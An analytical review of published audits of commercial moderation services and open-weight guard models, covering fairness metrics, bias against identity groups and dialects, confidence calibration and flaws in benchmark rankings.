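An auditor usually starts with a public dataset in which people have marked each comment as hateful or acceptable and noted which group it mentions. The auditor runs the comments through the service and calculates the false positive and false negative rates for each group. A service with the same error rates for every group meets a standard called equality of odds.

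In these audits, the "group" is the people a comment mentions, who may not include its author. The audits can show that a service wrongly blocks comments about gay people more often than comments about straight people. They don't measure whether gay users lose more posts, although that is likely if people often write about themselves.

Another common measure ignores errors and compares how often the service flags each group's comments:

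demographic parity difference = | P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B) |

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, whichever group they mention.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic comments | 200 | 100 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 40 | 45 |
| All comments flagged | 220 | 135 |

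The classifier flags 22% of one group's comments and 13.5% of the other's, a parity gap of 8.5 percentage points, although its error rates are identical. The gap comes entirely from the sample, which contains more toxic comments about group A. In general, if a classifier catches a share *r* of toxic comments and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable ones in both groups, then

parity gap = (*r* − *f*) × (difference between the groups' shares of toxic comments)

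A classifier that decides by coin flip has *r* equal to *f* and so a parity gap of zero, while a very good classifier can have a large gap. The parity gap is still useful when an auditor distrusts the labels, because the labellers' prejudices distort measured error rates but not flag rates.

Auditors can avoid the problem of unequal samples by writing pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Garg's team call the standard counterfactual token fairness. If *f*(*x*) is now the score for a sentence *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the set of sentences made by swapping its identity word for another, then

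counterfactual token fairness gap of *x* = average of | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) | over every *x*′ in Φ(*x*)

The gap for the pair about gay and straight people above is 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. A classifier meets the standard if no pair of scores differs by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

Some paired sentences should get different scores. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so Garg and colleagues concentrate on non-toxic comments, where they expect fewer such cases. They also note that a classifier can pass this test and fail on equality of odds, or the reverse. A classifier that flagged every sentence would show no gap between paired sentences.

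To find out why a service flags a sentence, auditors can hide words and see how the score changes. Suppose a service scores the post "proud lesbian" at 0.50, "lesbian" alone at 0.60, "proud" alone at 0.10, and a post with both words hidden at 0.10. Adding "lesbian" to the blank post raises the score by 0.50, and adding it after "proud" raises it by 0.40, so its average contribution is 0.45. The same calculation gives "proud" a contribution of −0.05. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the difference between the full post's score and the blank one's. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every combination of hidden and visible words. An 18-word sentence has more than 262,000 combinations, so in practice auditors estimate the values from a sample.

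### Five services and five million queries

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) applied all of these methods except the parity measure to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024 and ran the main tests twice, with consistent results.

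Their four English datasets contain different kinds of hate speech. Civil Comments has longer comments, averaging about 48 words, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. ToxiGen is largely machine-written and contains implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains implicit hate and stereotypes written by people. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of acceptable text that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful text that it missed.

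| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 33.2 (probably about 54) | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

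The miss rate that the 2025 paper reports for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks like a mistake. Half the dataset is hateful, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. This holds for the other four services. For OpenAI it gives 80.6%, but the paper reports an accuracy of 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a preliminary paper on four of the services, gives a miss rate of 56.0% and lists 33.2% as the false positive rate, so somebody probably copied a number into the wrong column. The 2025 paper reports that OpenAI has the lowest miss rate on this dataset, but at 54% it would do slightly worse than Amazon.

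No service did well on every kind of text. On short, explicit posts, all five flagged at least 41% of the acceptable ones. On ToxiGen, every service except Google probably missed more than half of the hateful sentences, and Google missed fewer only by also flagging 39% of the acceptable ones.

The results on Civil Comments may overstate how well the classifiers perform. The 2024 paper suggests that Amazon may have trained its classifier on this dataset. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, so its Perspective classifier may also have been trained on it. Jigsaw's documentation reports AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. In the audit, Perspective scored 0.97 on Civil Comments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other datasets.

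AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can show whether a poor result comes from the classifier or from the threshold chosen. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful sentences, yet its AUC there was 0.83. It usually scored hateful sentences higher than acceptable ones, but not high enough to reach the threshold. A platform worried about implicit hate could have caught much more of it by lowering the threshold, but would also have wrongly blocked more acceptable posts.

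### Which groups and words the services got wrong

The services tended to over-block content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. In the most extreme case, Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were acceptable, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Most services also under-blocked hate against disabled people, and hate against Asian and Latino people often got through, especially at Microsoft.

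The swapping test matched 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones and compared the scores of otherwise identical sentences. LGBTQIA+ words raised the hate score on average at every service. The effect for "gay" was 0.24, which could easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold. Amazon showed the strongest bias overall, against Muslim and Jewish people, and OpenAI showed the least. Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score, which fits the finding that hate against them often gets through.

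Hartmann and colleagues kept the sign of each difference, which Garg's formula removes. The sign shows which group a service treats worse, but positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average. The broader LGBTQ+ label had an effect of only 0.05, which badly understates the problem with "gay".

Some of the swaps were rough, such as replacing "arabic" with "christian" and "latina" with "white woman". Only 31 of the 9,190 sentence pairs from HateXplain concerned disability, and none of the artificial sentences did, so the test couldn't support a conclusion about disabled people.

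The word-hiding test confirmed that the services rely heavily on identity words. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 named a group. Amazon flagged a sentence reporting a Pew survey on Americans' unfavourable views of Jews, mainly because of the words "Jews" and "discriminated". Hateful sentences were more likely to get through if they contained positive words such as "lucky", "brave" or "health".

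Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged and 1,086 missed sentences from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15 to 27% of the wrongly flagged sentences at four services, but only 6% at Perspective, whose largest category was harmless uses of slurs and profanity. At Google, 35% described hateful topics without endorsing them. All five services also flagged counter-speech, in which someone criticises a hateful remark and often quotes it. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up 10% of the sampled sentences that OpenAI wrongly flagged.

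From the same reading, the researchers also judged that 7 to 12% of the missed sentences labeled hateful were not hateful, and that 2 to 13% of the sentences labeled acceptable were hateful. These labeling errors make the error rates in the table somewhat too high, but a service that misses half of all implicit hate would still perform poorly if the labels were corrected.

### What the providers left out

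A customer choosing among the five services in 2024 could have learned little of this from their documentation. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose the date or version of their underlying models. OpenAI gave its model's name and date but did not explain how it defined hate speech in practice. Google named its language model, PaLM 2, and defined its categories, but published no performance figures. Only Jigsaw described where its training data came from and gave customers real guidance on choosing a threshold.

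Google let its customers choose the threshold and warned them, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", even though they were paying for the scores. This arrangement makes responsibility hard to assign, because customers have to set a threshold for a classifier whose weaknesses only Google is in a position to know.

Finding those weaknesses takes money and time. Three of the five services charge for queries. Perspective is free but allowed only one query a second, and the word-hiding test took two weeks of continuous requests on Perspective and another two weeks on Microsoft's service. A small forum could check its classifier before switching it on by labeling a few hundred of its own posts and counting the errors, but it could hardly repeat the full audit.

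### Paraphrases and thresholds

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four commercial moderation services: OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai. They used 1,147 political comments from Reddit and a set of comments published by Jigsaw, which they sorted by the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation mentioned. They measured bias mainly by demographic parity, then repeated the comparison on comments that a separate classifier had rated as negative towards a group, to compare comments of similar tone.

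OpenAI had the largest gaps and Google the smallest. All four services did worst on sexual orientation, where OpenAI's gap was 13.2 points, compared with 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. The disability figure compares comments about physical disabilities with comments about other disabilities, so it doesn't measure how the service treats disabled people compared with everyone else.

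Gaps can also grow when a comment mentions more than one characteristic, which an auditor who checks each characteristic separately would miss. Among comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for ethnicity doubled to 10.4 points, while its gap for gender halved.

The study also tested whether small changes in wording affect which comments are flagged. Translating the comments into German and back changed the share flagged by at most 6.4 percentage points. Having GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, rewrite them changed the share by 20 to 32 points at OpenAI, depending on the dataset, compared with 7 to 14 at Perspective, 9 to 17 at Google and 5 to 13 at Clarifai. Only 35% of the Reddit comments that OpenAI had flagged were still flagged after rewriting.

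Some of these changes were correct. In one example, the rewriting turned "You are a NASTY WOMAN" into praise for a "fierce woman", which a service should not flag. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and judged that 35 (12%) had become harmless, far too few to explain why OpenAI stopped flagging most of the Reddit comments. Their measure may understate how often verdicts changed, because it compares the overall share flagged before and after, so a comment that becomes flagged cancels out one that stops being flagged.

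For services that return only scores, the study treated anything at or above 0.5 as unsafe. Jigsaw recommends a threshold of at least 0.7 for Perspective. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made Perspective fairer and Google less fair by the researchers' measure. A ranking of services at a single threshold can therefore depend as much on the auditor's choice of threshold as on the services, so a deployer should test at the threshold it plans to use.

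### Why the audits disagree

Google had the smallest parity gaps in Achara and Chhabra's study and the worst error rates in Hartmann's. Both results can be true because Google flagged so many comments of every kind that its flag rates were nearly equal across groups. On Civil Comments it flagged 98.2% of hateful comments and 58.4% of acceptable ones, so *r* − *f* in the formula above is about 0.40. For Amazon it is about 0.84. If one group's comments were toxic 10 percentage points more often than another's, Google's parity gap would be about 4 points and Amazon's more than 8, even though Amazon was far more accurate.

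Google's list of categories probably made this worse. It includes topics such as health, politics, and religion and belief. Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any category reached the threshold, so a polite comment about a synagogue could count as unsafe because it is about religion.

The same thing may explain why, in Hartmann's audit, Google wrongly flagged a great many sentences about Muslims even though swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. If a category for religion drove the scores, both words would raise them equally. This is only a possible explanation, because Hartmann's team tried to select just the relevant categories and found the high false positive rate under several configurations. In 2024 the team had also said it couldn't entirely rule out an error of its own.

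The studies also seem to contradict each other on OpenAI, which showed the least bias when Hartmann's team swapped identity words but the largest parity gaps in Achara and Chhabra's study. Part of the parity gap may come from the sample. With the error rates that Hartmann's team measured on Civil Comments, OpenAI would show a gap of 13.2 points without any bias if the share of toxic comments were 23 points higher for one group than for another. That is a big difference, and Achara and Chhabra don't report the shares, so some of the gap may well be real bias. The teams may also have tested different models, since one paper lists text-moderation-001 and the other text-moderation-007.

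The two audits do agree about sexual orientation. In one, it produced the largest parity gaps at all four services, and in the other, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score at all five. This is the best-supported finding about bias in these services, because the audits used methods with different weaknesses and both found the problem that Dixon and colleagues had described in 2018.

### Testing the filter that users meet

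A platform may add its own word lists, thresholds and human reviewers to a commercial service, so an audit of the service alone can't show what happens to a post. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter called AutoMod directly on Twitch, a live-streaming platform. Streamers can use AutoMod to hold suspect chat messages until a moderator approves or rejects them. The researchers set up streams that nobody else could see, and used automated accounts to send messages and record which ones appeared.

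An audit tested AutoMod on more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 6 to 7% on the two datasets of implicit hate. On DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers, it blocked 41% of both the hateful and the acceptable messages, so it did no better than chance.

AutoMod depended heavily on slurs to detect hate. The researchers took 110 hateful messages it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod caught all of them. They also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, a use that Twitch's guidelines explicitly allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. This is stronger evidence of failure than disagreement with a dataset's labels because the standard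 is Twitch's own. However, 20 phrases is a small sample, and a moderator watching the queue can still release a wrongly held message.

The researchers also found a filter that Twitch had not documented. Some messages, mostly ones with particular slurs, neither appeared in the chat nor reached AutoMod's queue. They think an earlier, platform-wide filter removed these messages. A customer who tested only AutoMod's documented settings would not have known about this filter. Finding it was difficult because Twitch kept banning the test accounts and the team had to create 30 developer accounts.

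Chatbots raise a similar problem, because developers reach a model through a programming interface while most people use a website. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 through both routes during one week in October 2025. They asked human and AI judges which answer was more heavily moderated. The figures below show for how many of the 100 statements a judge found one answer more moderated than the other.

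| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: programming interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: programming interface stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter than the programming interfaces, but their evidence is weak. The human annotators saw hardly any difference, and splits such as 6 to 4 or 18 to 13 could easily arise by chance. Only Claude Haiku found a large gap, and it agreed with the humans on just 14% of ChatGPT's answers. A fourth judge, a small classifier trained to detect moderated answers, rated the websites stricter overall, but only because of its results for ChatGPT. For Gemini, it labeled 89% of answers from the programming interface as moderated and 78% of those from the website,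 the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

The study shows that the programming interface and the website are set up differently. Gemini's answers were 34% longer through the programming interface, while ChatGPT's were almost twice as long on the website. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Because the researchers compared whole answers, they couldn't tell whether a cautious reply came from a separate classifier, hidden instructions or the model itself. They also included no harmless statements for comparison. Even so, an auditor who tests a chatbot through the programming interface can't assume that the results hold for the website.

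### Replies, replacements and newer models

Shukla's team sent their findings to Twitch before publication, but their paper reports no reply. None of the other audits reports a response or correction from a provider. The providers may have fixed some of these faults without saying so, and they have changed the products. OpenAI has since introduced a newer moderation model, omni-moderation, and Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, which prompted *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Part of the 2024 evidence therefore describes services that customers can no longer buy.

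The replacements seem to share at least one weakness with the older systems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems, including omni-moderation and some downloadable guards, on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it as an insult. No system reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

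The test was hard because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a reader often can't tell from the post. The same sentence might be friendly from one person and abusive from another, so a classifier given only the text can't label both correctly.

The result for OpenAI is also hard to interpret. Chance and Chang describe omni-moderation as returning probability scores, but elsewhere they list it among the systems that wrote out their reasons in response to a prompt. OpenAI's documentation describes a service that returns flags and scores. Until someone clarifies what the test queried, using the result to compare omni-moderation with the model it replaced would be unwise.

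## Audits of guard models that anyone can download

An auditor who tests a commercial service can't always tell which model produced the verdicts, as with Chance and Chang's result for omni-moderation. An auditor who tests an open-weight guard works with a known, fixed version, and anyone who downloads the same files can repeat the test years later.

Different releases of the same guard can perform very differently. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on examples generated from written safety policies. On social media messages, the first version of MD-Judge, an open-weight guard from OpenSafetyLab, caught 1.2% of the violations, while the second version caught 72.4%.

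Having the weights also frees the auditor from fees and rate limits, and gives access to the guard's confidence. Most guards built from language models give their verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model first calculates a raw score *z* for each word, and the auditor can convert the two scores into a probability:

P(unsafe) = e^*z*(unsafe) / (e^*z*(safe) + e^*z*(unsafe))

Kang and colleagues report that Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety provide no such figure. An auditor who has a guard model's weights can even retrain the model to test a theory about why it fails.

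The auditor still has to choose the instructions, the threshold and how to count borderline verdicts. In a ranking described below, one such choice moves a guard from first place to tenth.

### Three guards and 308,000 web sentences

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters and three guards in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). The filters remove harmful text from the data used to train language models. Two are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual vocabulary (Shutterstock). The other two are classifiers. One comes with Dolma, an open collection of training text, and the other is HateBERT, which was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guards are Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the first version of MD-Judge.

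The researchers ran all seven filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked which genders and regions the sentences mentioned. They report a total of 308,308 sentences, but their two subsets, 72,659 that at least one filter flagged and 257,210 that none did, add up to about 21,600 more. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The guards flagged only 1.5 to 4.2% of the sentences that every filter had passed. The comparison between groups uses the sentences that at least one filter had rejected, so the percentages of sentences flagged below are much higher.

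| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
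| Central America | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

All three guards flagged sentences about transgender people at least roughly 1.5 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. They also flagged sentences about women more often than those about men, and Llama Guard 3 flagged sentences about Central America almost fifteen times as often as those about Western Europe.

The paper's conclusion that marginalised groups are over-flagged "across systems" is too broad. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two filter classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate. The text also reports that all three guards flag non-binary mentions more than mentions of men, but the paper's table shows that Llama Guard 3 flagged the two about equally and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions less.

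The larger problem is that the sentences about different groups may differ in what else they contain. Of the sentences about Central America, 99.3% contained a word on the sexual word list, and many may have come from pornographic sites or advertisements. A guard that flags explicit text regardless of whom it describes would also show a large gap here. But earlier research cited in the paper found that such lists also flag harmless identity terms, so the word list can't reliably show whether the gap comes from explicit text or from the group mentioned.

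This is harder to resolve because the comparison includes only sentences that a filter had flagged. The table therefore can't show how often guards block ordinary mentions of Guatemala, such as a sentence about Guatemalan coffee. A word-swapping test like the one Hartmann's team ran on commercial services would help. The researchers could replace "Guatemalan" with "Norwegian" in the same sentences and rerun the guards, which would require little more than computing time.

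They also measured how far the guards agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Llama Guard 3 agreed less with both, with a kappa of 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

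Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in policy. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

### What the annotators would have kept

Human annotators in the audit would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guards flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Some of the examples are persuasive, including a film review that compares a drag queen character to the activist Sylvia Rivera. But 91.3% isn't a false positive rate, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar figure in a real product.

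The annotators, two linguistics undergraduates interning on the team, read 500 sentences. The sample deliberately over-represented cases where the filters and guards disagreed, which are likely to be borderline. This can skew the share of flagged sentences that people would keep. For example, suppose people would keep 60% of the sentences that all three guards flag and 95% of those that only one flags. They would keep 77.5% of the flagged sentences in a collection split evenly between the two kinds, but 91.5% in a sample where only a tenth are of the first kind. Weighting the results to match the full collection would correct for this, but the paper doesn't report a weighted figure.

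The students' task also differed from the guards'. The students decided whether to remove a sentence from training data, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. One student wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. All three guards had flagged the advertisement, which would have been correct under a policy against promoting prostitution.

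The guards received each web sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. This was an odd task for all of them, especially MD-Judge. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested the same release of MD-Judge only on chatbots' answers, because some guards are trained specifically for those.

The two students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which is consistent with each student removing about a sixth of the sentences and both removing the same 9% or so. If the paper counts a sentence as kept unless both students rejected it, they kept about 91% of all the sentences, flagged or not. A guard's flag would then have been almost useless for predicting which sentences the students wanted to remove. That could mean that the guards are very poor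 at borderline cases, or that the students were applying a different standard.

Stranisci and colleagues reasonably call the annotation a first pass that can establish the direction of the disagreement. The guards flag sentences that careful readers would keep, but how often they do so on ordinary text is still unknown.

### Five dialects and a control with typing errors

In *Not Safe for All*, published in August 2026, Kim, Choi and Kim controlled better for differences in content by giving filters the same requests in different dialects. They started with 4,616 prompts for image generators in standard American English, 2,216 of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. They then tested two downloadable filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service.

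| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 8.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 2.8 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 8.6 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 1.3 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 6.5 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, and almost three times as many in Chicano English, but it flagged fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service instead missed slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard English.

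Kim and colleagues also criticise LatentGuard for "over-flagging" harmful prompts, because it caught 52% of them in African American English and 37% in standard English. This is a strange complaint, since a filter should catch harmful prompts. LatentGuard's false positives doubled on harmless prompts in African American English, which is better evidence of unfairness.

Any unusual spelling might confuse a filter, so the researchers needed to separate dialect from mere unfamiliarity. They added random typing errors to each standard prompt until it differed from the original as much as the dialect version did. They measured the difference with CLIP, a model that represents text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. They then subtracted the effect of the typing errors:

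bias gap = change caused by dialect − change caused by typing errors

Typing errors, the control, barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, but the gap was 28.3 percentage points for Chicano English and 16.8 for African American English. Typing errors explain more of the other two filters' results than the paper acknowledges. They raised LatentGuard's false positives by 2.5 to 5.2 points, enough to account for most of the increase in African American English and all of it in Jamaican English. They also account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points by which OpenAI's detection rate fell in Jamaican English.

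Typing errors are an imperfect control because they can garble the words a filter detects. In one harmful prompt, they turned "grotesque" into "grotgsque", and NSFW-T's score fell from 0.77 to 0.13. The dialect versions also differed from the originals in ways unrelated to dialect. The African American version of a harmless skateboarding prompt described "a sick jump trick and stuff", and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The word "sick" alone may have caused the increase. Rewriting the prompts in casual standard English would have been a better comparison.

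No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. The researchers had another model translate the dialect versions back into standard English and found that the meaning and toxicity had barely changed. Mistranslation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check can't show that anyone talks this way, and the researchers don't claim that the prompts represent any community's speech.

With access to the weights, they then tested whether training data could explain the gap. They retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on standard English alone, and its false positive rate in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect prompts made up just 1% of the training data, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. It is encouraging that such a small change worked, but the test was easy. The harmless prompts came from one dataset and the harmful ones from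 another, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the datasets. The test prompts also came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, and prompts from real speakers would be a harder test.

### How far to trust a confidence score

A deployer might want to block messages that a guard rates as almost certainly harmful and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the guard's probabilities are reliable. A guard is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure sorts *N* verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

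expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (verdicts in the bin / *N*) × | accuracy − average confidence |

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. In 80 of them its confidence averages 95%, but only 64 (80%) are correct. In the other 20 its confidence averages 65%, and 12 (60%) are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13, or 13%.

In an October 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues tested nine open-weight guards on 12 datasets. Newer versions have since replaced several of these guards. The best guard for screening prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4%, and the best for screening answers, MD-Judge, had 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor, so every guard's average was poor. The guards they examined in detail were mostly overconfident and gave a large share of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence.

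The averages hide large differences between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9% on a test set from OpenAI and 68% on HarmBench. Because every HarmBench request is harmful, the 68% error almost certainly means the guard confidently allowed most of them.

The researchers also tested guards on blank text. One of NVIDIA's Aegis guards gave a prompt consisting of a blank space only a 29% chance of being safe. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank answer a 63% chance of being safe when it followed a harmless question, but only 16% when it followed a harmful one. Llama Guard 3 was therefore reacting largely to the question when it was supposed to judge the answer, which could lead a product to block a good refusal.

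A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant of 3 turns 99% confidence into 82%. The verdict doesn't change, because the same word still has the higher score. In the study, this usually reduced calibration error by only a few points, and it increased the error for MD-Judge. The researchers chose the constant on one dataset and applied it to the rest, as a deployer without its own labelled data would have to do.

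The rarity of harmful requests also distorts confidence scores. If a 90% confidence score is accurate on a test set that is half harmful, then, other things being equal, the same score means about a 0.9% chance that a request is harmful when only one in 1,000 is.

Liu's team excluded commercial services because those services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". A customer who wanted to treat OpenAI's scores as probabilities would first need to check them against a labelled sample.

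### Benchmarks and the people who build them

Most deployers will consult a benchmark ranking and never run their own audit. A benchmark is a useful audit if its examples and labels suit the deployer's product and its builder does not favour any of the models tested.

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 pieces of text. All three work for Domyn, which has no guard in the ranking. They ranked the guards by recall, the share of harmful content each one caught, arguing that missing harmful content is more dangerous than flagging safe content. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with 84%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is five times its size, caught 25%, and they describe such guards as dangerously conservative.

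The table shows percentages for six of the guards. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's recall and precision. The paper's charts show higher rates for all of these guards except Qwen Guard, so the paper must contain an error. The last column covers the benchmark's 154 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests for testing chatbots.

| Guard | Unsafe text caught | Safe text flagged | StrongREJECT requests caught |
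|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84 | 46 | 55 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Safety | 77 | 31 | 100 |
| IBM Granite Guardian | 69 | 25 | 100 |
| Google ShieldGemma | 45 | 12 | 89 |
| Meta Llama Guard 4 | 33 | 11 | 93 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25 | 7 | 83 |

The winner flagged almost half of the safe text. The ranking used recall alone, so a guard that blocked everything would have come first. Qwen Guard catches 6.7 percentage points more of the unsafe text than Nemotron Safety, but it also flags 14.9 points more of the safe text. On this benchmark, where 55% of the text is unsafe, Qwen Guard is the better choice if a miss is at least about twice as bad as a wrongful block. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a miss has to be about 2,200 times as bad. That may be true for help with biological weapons, but it is hard to believe for profanity, one of the benchmark's eight categories.

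Qwen Guard's first place also depends on the authors counting its third verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard's recall would have been 47%, putting it tenth, and by the same calculation its false positive rate would have dropped to about 7%. A deployer can choose either setting, so the ranking should have two entries for the guard.

The labels are an even bigger problem. About 85% of the text comes from a dataset in which the authors labelled anything with a Perspective score above 0.5 as unsafe. At 0.7, the lowest threshold Jigsaw recommends, about three quarters of that unsafe text would have counted as safe. The benchmark therefore largely measures whether guards' labels match those Perspective gives at a strict threshold, and Perspective is itself a gatekeeper model with well-documented biases.

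This helps explain why Llama Guard 4 looks so bad overall. It caught only 22% of the unsafe text from the Perspective-labelled dataset, but more than 90% of the requests in both HarmBench and StrongREJECT. For a chatbot, the StrongREJECT results are probably more relevant, and Qwen Guard does badly on them.

GuardBench comes from a more independent source, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best scored 86%, while guards from NVIDIA and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. IBM neither built the benchmark nor chose its examples, though it had a reason to publicise a ranking it had won. Its announcement doesn't report the two kinds of error separately,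 so a deployer can't tell how much acceptable content the top model blocks.

In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 datasets into a benchmark called GuardEval, trained their own guard model, GGuard, on most of it and tested GGuard on the rest. The researchers work at Fordham University and two universities in Qatar, and received funding from a Qatari state research council. They report that GGuard came first with an F1 score of 0.832, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3.

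GGuard had an advantage over its rivals on GuardEval because only GGuard had been trained on data with the same sources and labelling rules as the test. The authors removed 202 near-duplicates between the training and test data, which prevents GGuard from relying on memorised answers but doesn't remove the advantage. WildGuard also did better on its own developers' test, scoring 0.889 there and 0.278 on GuardEval. On five outside datasets, GGuard had the highest average score but came first on only two.

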